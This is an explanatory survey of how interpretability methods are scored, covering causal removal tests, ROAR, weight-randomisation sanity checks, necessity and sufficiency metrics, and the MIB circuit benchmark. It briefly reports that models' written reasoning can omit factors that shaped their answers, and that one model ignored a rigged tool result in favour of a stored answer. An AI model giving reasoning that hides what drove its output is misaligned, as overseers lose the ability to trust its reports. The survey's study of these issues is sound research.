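# Measuring the quality of interpretability methods: causality, modularity and temporal resolution

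## What is scored and by which three criteria

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why AI systems behave as they do. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) set by an automatic training process. Developers design the training, but they usually do not know what procedure the trained network follows, so they have to find out by experiment.

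Some of the explanations researchers have found this way turned out to be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers in the field commonly mistake hypotheses for conclusions, and it lists convincing interpretations that later failed. So researchers need to test the methods themselves.

An explanation method takes an AI system, usually with one or more inputs, and returns a claim about why the system behaves as it does. The score applies to that claim, which can take quite different forms.

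### Four kinds of explanation

An input attribution gives each part of an input a number for how much it mattered. If a classifier marks a film review as negative, the attribution might put most of the weight on the word "dull".

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out some task. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe one that Chris Olah and colleagues traced in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Neurons near the input respond to small striped patches, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine the lines into curves. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences are enough to describe it.

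A feature dictionary covers a network's internal states more broadly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network, learns to rewrite each internal state as a mix of a few features from a long list. One feature might stand for Texas, for example. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the training rewards readable features, so a person or another model has to label each one after training by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

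Agents are models that work through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results. An explanation of an agent's run identifies what decided the outcome. Šekrst and Geld describe a test in which a model received a result from a rigged tool, ignored it and repeated its earlier answer. The proposed explanation was that the model had reused a stored answer instead of the tool's result, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

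The film-review attribution concerns a single output, while the claim about the Texas feature concerns a single component over every input that might activate it. Both are local explanations, but in different senses, which causes confusion. Sharkey and colleagues use "local" only for attributions of one decision and "global" for studies of what a component does across a whole class of decisions, even though such a study may cover one neuron among millions.

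A system-level method explains how the parts of a whole network or agent together produce its behaviour. Collecting local results does not automatically produce such an explanation. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, measure how a single prediction responds to small changes in the input. *Causal-INSIGHT* (2026) notes that neither was designed to recover how influences move through a system over time. It proposes a method that combines the responses to many small input changes into one graph showing which variables influence which, and after what delay.

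### Changing a network from the inside

While a network processes an input, each of its components produces numbers called activations. Researchers can read and overwrite any of them. In an intervention, researchers set an input or an internal value by hand and observe what changes downstream.

Ablation, the crudest kind, removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its activation with zero or an average. Activation patching is more delicate. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "the capital of France is". The researcher replaces one of its activations with the corresponding activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries something that matters for the difference between the two prompts. The Italy prompt is a counterfactual input, a version of the original that differs in one known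 property. The test does not detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer has to be a city.

An intervention can confirm a guess about how a model reaches its answer. Anthropic researchers asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their map of its internal features suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas" and from there at "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this the best standard available, with the reservation that the features belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate the original model, although the changed answer came from the original.

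### Plausible is not the same as faithful

People can learn little about a model from how convincing they find an explanation of it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation.

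An explanation can be faithful to how a model reached its answer even if the answer is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also cites experiments in which people found models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong. The reasoning text that many language models write before answering can also mislead. It reads like a derivation, but according to *State over Tokens* (2025) it can leave out factors that affected the final answer.

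User studies are a poor test of whether a tool's explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, so the tool would do well in a user study even though all its explanations were false.

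Researchers usually can't look up the right answer, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Human-written answer keys also fail because they record how a person thinks the task should be done, and the model may do it differently. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data offer something close to one. Researchers can also build a toy network by hand and check whether a method recovers the design. In related work, two neuroscientists tried their field's tools on a microprocessor. For ordinary models, researchers use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports.

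Without an answer key, researchers can't easily tell which explanation of a model is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research teams that proposed apparently valid but contradictory mechanisms for how the same model performs the same algorithmic task.

A badly chosen score can reward a false explanation. Natural language autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld's paper discusses, turn an activation into an English description and then rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Suppose the description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is used to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to locate the state. If the description instead gave a false purpose, such as inferring the reader's social class, the score would change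 only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. Changing the state and observing the model's behavior could expose the error.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so they want faithfulness measured by degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

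### Three questions

The criteria that matter most for what follows are causality, modularity and temporal resolution.

- **Causality:** does the explanation name what makes the difference to the behaviour?
- **Modularity:** do the parts it names work separately, so that someone can study or change one with little effect on the jobs of the others?
- **Temporal resolution:** when does each thing happen, and how short an interval can the method distinguish?

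The three criteria are not equally mature. Metrics for causality are well developed. There are several metrics for modularity, but they disagree. Researchers measure temporal resolution mostly indirectly, using different units of time that range from network layers to training steps.

An invented example shows how widely a method's scores on the three criteria can differ. An agent is booking a train ticket for a user who would rather travel on Thursday, but one email contains the line "Tuesday also works", and the agent books Tuesday.

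Suppose a researcher deletes lines from the emails one at a time and reruns the agent each time. Without the Tuesday line, the agent books Thursday. This shows that the line affected the booking, but the method doesn't distinguish between parts of the agent, and it cannot show whether the agent settled on the day early or at the last moment.

A colleague sorts the network's components into two groups. Ablating one group breaks the comparison of fares but leaves the reading of dates intact, and ablating the other does the reverse, so the groups are separate. The colleague's method then attributes the Tuesday booking to the fare group, which is wrong because the agent still books Tuesday when that group is ablated. The method also doesn't show when any of these computations happen.

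Someone else trains a decoder, a small model that predicts a fact from the activations, and finds that it can first recover "Tuesday" at step four of nine. The timing is precise, but replacing those activations with their "Thursday" counterparts doesn't change the booking. The same components also encode the fares, so no one can alter the date without affecting the prices.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn that a system may not use the information a decoder finds in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes two similar problems. A feature dictionary can look tidy and meaningful even though its features play no part in producing the behaviour, and a faithful circuit can be too large for anyone to understand.

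Other work uses different criteria. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for explanations that are faithful, legible and broad enough to hold beyond the examples that suggested them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would raise the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. They treat causality as a requirement rather than a virtue to weigh against the others, so they don't count an explanation as a valid mechanistic explanation unless it traces a step-by-step causal chain.

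### Where the questions come from

The causal question comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) surveys manipulability theories, which hold that changing a cause is a way to change its effect. A barometer reading correlates with the weather, but moving the needle does not bring rain. Patching an activation applies the same test to a network.

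Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use a classic definition from philosophy in which a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and their organisation in space and time. They complain that many interpretability studies find a component with a causal effect without working out what it does or in what order things happen. On this definition, a complete explanation covers causes, parts and timing.

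Neuroscientists have long judged their own tools in these terms. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* (Verma and Kumar, 2022) starts with lesions, meaning damage to a known place in the brain. The French physician Paul Broca had a patient who understood speech but could say only "tan", and an autopsy found damage in the left frontal lobe. This suggests that the area is necessary for speaking, but it doesn't show that speaking and understanding are separate. To show that, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs speaking but not understanding, and damage to another does the reverse. Researchers now use the same idea in scores for neural networks.

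Resolution in space and time limits what each instrument can show. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. It has the finest spatial detail of the non-invasive methods for awake people, but its timing is on the order of seconds and its evidence is only correlational. Scalp electrodes track brain activity at the speed of behaviour but locate it poorly. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* calls this trade-off between spatial and temporal resolution the "resolution problem".

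All of this evidence has weaknesses. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, report that permanent damage to the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements, impairs people's ability to hold back such movements, while briefly switching the area off with a magnetic pulse improves it. So the result of a lesion can depend on how the experimenter makes it. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that, on the classical view, inference from a double dissociation already assumes that the mind is modular, which critics have long disputed. Networks are easier to study in one respect. He and colleagues note that swapping the internal state from one input for that from another is often technically infeasible in a brain but is a popular experiment in networks.

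### Levels of explanation

Interpretability researchers can also use a framework from neuroscience to separate different kinds of claims. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system, and He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices in some notation and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or silicon carry out the steps.

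He et al. and Vilas et al. both want interpretability researchers to work on all three levels, since a finding at one level narrows the options at the others. A test has to match the level of the claim it scores. For example, a researcher might claim that a model finds the subject of a sentence, works out whether it is singular or plural and then picks the verb form. This claim is about an algorithm, and finding some neurons that respond to plural nouns supports only a small part of it. He et al. think that much existing work is at the level of implementation, and that the question of what the system is computing gets too little attention.

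### The argument for explaining the whole

The philosophers Kästner and Crook have a more basic objection to much explainable-AI research. They use the term "divide and conquer" for its approach of developing many separate methods and matching one to each situation. For instance, an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan might be given an attribution. Each explanation may be fine for its purpose. But they argue that no collection of them, however large, reveals how the system works as a whole, and that people need to know this to predict what it will do in untested situations.

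The main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. An attribution would correctly highlight the label but would not explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers found the answer inside the network, where some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about those neurons can predict the same mistake for other objects and labels.

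Kästner and Crook still recommend taking networks apart, as long as researchers coordinate their methods and also put the pieces back together. Olah and colleagues put the pieces of their curve circuit back together. One of them set the weights of a small network by hand, following the explanation of the circuit, and the network responded to images much as the original did.

However, these examples are not enough to establish the argument, because neither explains a whole system. The curve research explains the first five layers of one image classifier, and the CLIP result depended on one kind of neuron. The examples do support the view that knowing what components do across many inputs helps with new cases in a way that explanations of single outputs do not.

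Kästner and Crook also argue that large models are not too big for this. They say researchers need not examine every parameter, because patterns recur within a network and because, unlike with a brain, researchers have complete access and can run any experiment they like. The harder problem may be speed, since developers release new systems faster than anyone can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook reply that findings about one model may carry over to the next, but their reasons for expecting this are mainly theoretical.

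## Testing causality by removing inputs and components

A simple way to test whether something causes a behaviour is to remove it and see what changes. The researcher in the train-booking example did this by deleting one email line at a time. Researchers have based scores on the same idea, first for parts of an input, such as pixels and words, and later for parts of the network.

### Deleting pixels and words

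Suppose an attribution method has ranked the pixels of a goldfish photo by importance. In a deletion test, a researcher removes pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and after each step records the probability that the classifier assigns to "goldfish". If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, the probability now rises quickly and the area is large.

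*RISE* (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion curves as an alternative to comparing attributions with human-drawn boxes around the object, because human annotations like these may not match what the classifier uses. Researchers still use the curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get a single score.

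The usual scores for text are comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the most important words are gone, and sufficiency, which measures how far it falls when only those words remain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* applies them to language models in this form:

comprehensiveness = average over k of [log p(a | x) − log p(a | x without its top k tokens)]

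sufficiency = average over k of [log p(a | x) − log p(a | only the top k tokens of x)]

Here x is the input, a is the answer, and a token is a word or part of a word. k ranges from 1 to 5 for short prompts and from 1% to 5% of the tokens for long ones.

In the film review example, suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. Removing the word "dull" lowers the probability to 0.45, so the k = 1 term in comprehensiveness is log(0.90/0.45), or about 0.69. Keeping only "dull" gives a probability of 0.81, so the k = 1 term in sufficiency is log(0.90/0.81), or about 0.11. A faithful attribution has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

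Both formulas treat the top k tokens as equally important, even if one has ten times the attribution weight of another. *Noiser* (2025) therefore uses "soft" versions, which mask random parts of each token's internal vector in proportion to the token's weight.

A method can also score well because it computes almost the same thing as the test. Value Zeroing is an attribution method that sets a feature to zero and records the change in the model's prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that, in theory, no method should beat it on deletion and insertion tests that record changes in probability. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class changes, which weakens this advantage. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar problem with a faithfulness score that checks whether the attributions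 add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on a reference input. Some methods always pass this check because they are designed to produce attributions with that sum.

### Inputs the model never saw

A photo with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. If the classifier fails on it, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the image may be too unfamiliar. A deletion curve can't distinguish between these explanations.

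Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much accuracy a classifier loses because photos with pixels removed are unfamiliar to it. Their classifier reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the classifier on photos altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The altered photos still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, so most of the original drop came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with such photos.

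The result also depends on the filler that replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with fillers including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed with the filler, so a researcher could pick a filler that favours a preferred method.

Even in a linear model, where nothing is hidden, the way inputs are removed can change which one looks most important. Consider a model that computes 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. If the researcher instead adds random noise of the same size to either input, the output moves three times as much for x₁, so x₁ looks more important. A proof for linear models shows that filling with zeros favours methods that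 multiply each input by its weight, such as Integrated Gradients, while adding noise favours methods that use the weight alone, such as plain gradients. Both rankings are valid because they rest on different definitions of "removing" an input.

Insertion rankings were more stable across fillers, but this stability came from a flaw in the test. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of filler, which is far from anything the model has seen. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from such unfamiliar images, so the test mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image look more normal. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal.

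The goal was a filler that removes information while keeping the image familiar to the network. No existing filler did both, not even those generated by an inpainting model. Many images made entirely of filler still got confident predictions, though they should contain no evidence for any class. The proposed alternative is an image generated to activate no features in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it, and it makes the filler depend on the model being tested.

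A network can also change mechanism without lowering the score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises attributions directly for the insertion curve. Scores stayed high even after ablation of the internal features that had supported the original prediction, and black images with no content could also produce high confidence. The selected pixels were enough to produce the answer, but the network could use different internal features to reach it.

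### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them. An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The researcher replaces the top 10% with the average colour, trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The researcher then repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A good attribution method should cause a large fall in accuracy, because it has removed the information that a new model would need.

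An initial test of retraining after feature removal used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

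On real photos, three methods that were standard at the time (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did worse than choosing pixels at random and no better than an edge filter that ignores the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random choice.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) argues that ROAR was unfair to the standard methods. An attribution can be negative, meaning that a feature counts against the predicted class. In a photo of a husky, for example, the pointed ears might support "wolf" more than "husky" and get a negative score. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so the ears stay in place. The new model, trained on the altered photos, then learns to recognise huskies by their ears, and its accuracy stays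 high. The attribution therefore gets a poor ROAR score even though it described the original model correctly.

ROAR tests whether an attribution identifies all the useful information in the data, while an attribution is supposed to show what one particular model uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions, but argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original model.

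Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, delete the rest and retrain. In one example with 90% of the features removed, this gave over 20% higher accuracy than ROAR's procedure, even though the altered images looked alike. They also suggest retraining only the network's final layer, which leaves most of the original model intact. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than retraining everything. However, Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top-ranked features and retraining in 2018, and the methods' scores were too close to tell the methods apart. Keeping these features may therefore fail to distinguish a good attribution from a mediocre one, while removing them can give a correct attribution a low score.

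The shape of the removed area matters too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared two ways of deleting half of each photo in a set of bird photos. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation, even though neither deletion used any information about the model.

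Blurring real attribution maps makes the deleted pixels clump together. It cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing method improved it in 74. A better ROAR score is therefore not enough to show that an attribution contains more information about the model.

Another test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), skips retraining and fills each hole with a noisy mixture of surrounding values. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) explains that the outline of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. For example, a retrained model can identify a bird from a bird-shaped hole. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that ROAR's ranking of methods can change when researchers remove the least important pixels first instead of the most important. But ROAD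 also favors blurry maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

The work on video anomalies regenerates the input without the feature and compares the effect with deleting the same number of randomly chosen items. Regeneration should produce more natural inputs, though Cai and colleagues warn that a generative model gives the researcher less control over what else changes. None of these approaches has settled the matter. A removal score is more trustworthy if the ranking stays the same when the filler or the removal order changes, and if the method beats random blocks as well as random pixels.

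### Scrambling the model

An attribution meant to explain a trained model should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They left the input intact and replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, then compared the attribution maps from before and after.

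Scrambling the network substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, a person could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the ranking of positive and negative pixels had lost almost all similarity to the original.

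A companion test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. This network had learned no real relation between images and labels, so its attributions should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels. But Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Researchers still use the weight test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to SEAMS, a method whose maps also resemble edge detection. After every weight was randomised, the regions that SEAMS selected on 100 images overlapped the original ones by only 0.042 on average, where 1 would mean identical regions. SplitLRP, one of the methods in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), does much worse, because its maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original ones after the last three layers were randomised. The two results are not directly comparable, since the first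 test randomised the whole network and the second only part of it.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that some researchers argue the test's outcome depends on the images. When these researchers used pictures that combine several objects or parts of objects, methods that had failed the original test, including Guided Backprop, passed. *Hidden Monotonicity* also acknowledges important shortcomings of scrambling from the top down and treats the test as a complement to others. Even a clear pass is weak evidence for a method. One that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because the pattern would change with the weights.

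### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers can run removal tests on a network's components as well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose three scores for this as part of a broader evaluation framework. Let S be a set of components, B a behaviour and M the model's average performance on B:

necessity = 1 − M(without S) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(only S) / M(full model)

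specificity = |effect of ablating S on B| / sum of |effect of ablating S| over B and a set of control behaviours

"Without S" means with S ablated, and "only S" means with everything else ablated.

Suppose a model's accuracy on questions about capital cities is 0.90. Without a group of attention heads, accuracy falls to 0.18, and with that group alone it is 0.63. Necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.63/0.90 = 0.7. The heads account for most of the model's accuracy on this task, but other components also contribute. Suppose ablating the heads also lowers accuracy by 0.06 on arithmetic and 0.12 on grammar. The loss on capitals is 0.72, so specificity is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06 + 0.12) = 0.8.

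Specificity depends on which behaviours the researcher chooses as controls, and leaving out one that suffers badly improves the score. Guessing distorts necessity and sufficiency. If the questions have four options, a model with nothing useful left still scores about 0.25. If the full model scores 0.90, necessity cannot get much above 1 − 0.25/0.90 = 0.72, and a useless component gets a sufficiency of about 0.28. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with that of the same number of random components, which exposes this kind of problem.

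Redundancy is harder to handle. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, and either can produce the right answer alone. If a researcher ablates just one, the other takes over and accuracy stays at 0.90, so accuracy falls only when the researcher ablates both.

| What the researcher tests | Full model | Without it | It alone | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attention heads above | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
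| Pathway A, with B as a backup | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Pathways A and B together | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| One step of a two-step chain | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |

Each pathway is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ablates one component at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the output would discard both and miss the whole mechanism. The last row shows the opposite case, in which two components pass information along a chain and neither is sufficient alone.

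Removing components in groups could in principle reveal redundancy that removing them one at a time misses, but the number of groups grows quickly. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and even more groups of three. Inputs can also be redundant. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting only one of those words may not change the model's output.

Barez and colleagues say that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve because redundant pathways are common in real models. A circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. This is a good reason to report separate scores for necessity and sufficiency instead of a single verdict.

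### A shared benchmark for circuits

For a long time, researchers each scored circuits in their own way, on their own examples. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which provides a shared set of tasks, models and metrics. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and another scores methods for finding individual variables inside a network.

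The circuit track has four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". The other tasks are adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering multiple-choice school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has an easy and a hard set. Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because few researchers had studied them, so that methods could not benefit from years of tuning on familiar examples.

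The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). All are small by the standards of 2026. The benchmark does not score every model on every task, because a circuit for a task the model cannot do would mean little. For example, GPT-2 gets 92% of the indirect-object sentences right but only 6% of the colour questions.

MIB tests a circuit by keeping the circuit's connections unchanged and replacing the values of all other connections with those from a counterfactual input. In one MIB example, Nick and John have been at a car dealership and Nick offers a nail to someone, so the correct next word is "John". In one counterfactual version, John offers the nail, so the correct next word is "Nick". The connections outside the circuit then push the model towards "Nick", but a good circuit keeps the model's answer as "John".

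Using values from a real run also partly addresses the objection about unfamiliar inputs, since each component takes only values it would actually produce. But the combination of values from two runs can still be new to the network.

The choice of counterfactual largely determines what the circuit has to do. If the second sentence used different random names, the circuit would only have to prefer "John" to a name that isn't in the first sentence, rather than tell John and Nick apart. MIB therefore fixes the counterfactuals for each input. It also has a private test set, and developers have to upload their circuits to get scores on it. For the indirect-object task, this set contains names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set, so a circuit that depends on particular names should do worse on it.

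### From one circuit to a score for a method

MIB measures the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

The quantity m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that fits the counterfactual input. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, so a higher m means that the right answer is more probable relative to the other one. The empty circuit is the network with every component ablated.

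Suppose m is 3 for the full network, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test. Then f = (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the preference. Subtracting the empty circuit's value corrects for what the model would do with nothing intact, a correction the necessity and sufficiency ratios don't make.

A larger circuit usually recovers more, and a researcher can choose the size. To take away that freedom, MIB asks each method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to half of them, and adds the full network as the end point. It plots f against k, the share of connections in the circuit, and summarises the curve in two ways:

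CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = area under f(k), from k = 0 to k = 1

CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = area between f(k) and 1, from k = 0 to k = 1

If f rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first 10% of connections and then stays at 1, the area under the curve (CPR) is 0.95 and the area between the curve and 1 (CMD) is 0.05.

CPR can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can favor that answer more strongly than the full network does. In the example above, a circuit with m = 5 has f = (5 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1.5. If f were 2 over half of the range and 1 over the rest, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. CPR counts the excess as a success, while CMD counts it as an error. CPR is therefore better for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD is better for learning how the model does the task,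 including which components hinder it.

A method can do well on both CPR and CMD by using different circuits for each. MIB selects the connections with the highest positive scores for CPR, and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. One leading method has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on the same task and model. A single set of circuits could not achieve both, because if f averages 1.85, its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, is at least 0.85.

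Ratios of this kind can also have a denominator close to zero, and values far above 1 or below 0 are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note both problems in a closely related score and mention a bounded alternative from 2026.

### How well circuit-finding methods do

The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch every connection in turn and record the effect, but this is too slow for larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of m. A refinement averages the slope over several points between the original and counterfactual inputs. Node attribution patching scores whole components instead of connections. Information flow routes looks for similarity between what one component writes and what the next one reads, without using interventions. Uniform gradient sampling learns which connections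 it can cut without changing the model's behaviour.

These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report for the public test set, where 0 is best:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Llama, indirect object | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
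| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP with averaged slopes | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |

On the indirect-object task the best methods come close to a perfect score, and EAP with averaged slopes does best overall. All the methods do worse on the hard science questions.

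The exact method's 0.49 on Qwen is surprising, since EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because each run takes so long. They also point out that exact patching measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. Redundant pathways would cause this error. But EAP has the same limitation, and gradient sampling, which considers many connections together, does not perform best either.

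The poor results for node attribution patching come partly from how MIB counts circuit size. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, so these circuits reach the size limit quickly. The information flow routes method did worse than random circuits in two of the four columns, but better in most of the full set of comparisons.

Most CMD scores were similar on the public and private test sets, so the circuits for indirect objects did not depend on particular names. CPR was less consistent on the hard science questions. The CPR of EAP with averaged slopes fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, where random circuits score 0.25.

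Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop turned MIB into a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit-finding methods from three teams.

Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, their best version was better at finding helpful connections, with a CPR of 2.43 against 1.85 for EAP with averaged slopes. It was no better at imitating the model, as its CMD stayed at 0.03.

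Nikankin and colleagues discarded connections whose effect was positive on some data samples and negative on others, and used an optimisation program to assemble the circuit. On the indirect-object task, their CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen. For Llama on the colour questions, however, it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. The colour task has only 50 private test questions.

Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Their CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 matched the best result, but on the same task with Qwen they got 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. On arithmetic with Llama they got 0.54, compared with 0.01 for plain EAP.

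CMD scores on indirect objects had little room to improve, and the leading methods differ by only about 0.01, though Arad and colleagues call the improvements notable. These gaps may mean nothing, because the paper labels all its scores as private-set results, but its figures for the older methods match those MIB reports for the public set. The large failures are more informative, since they show that a method that finds an almost perfect circuit in GPT-2 can miss most of the mechanism for the same task in Qwen.

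## Testing causality by swapping internal values

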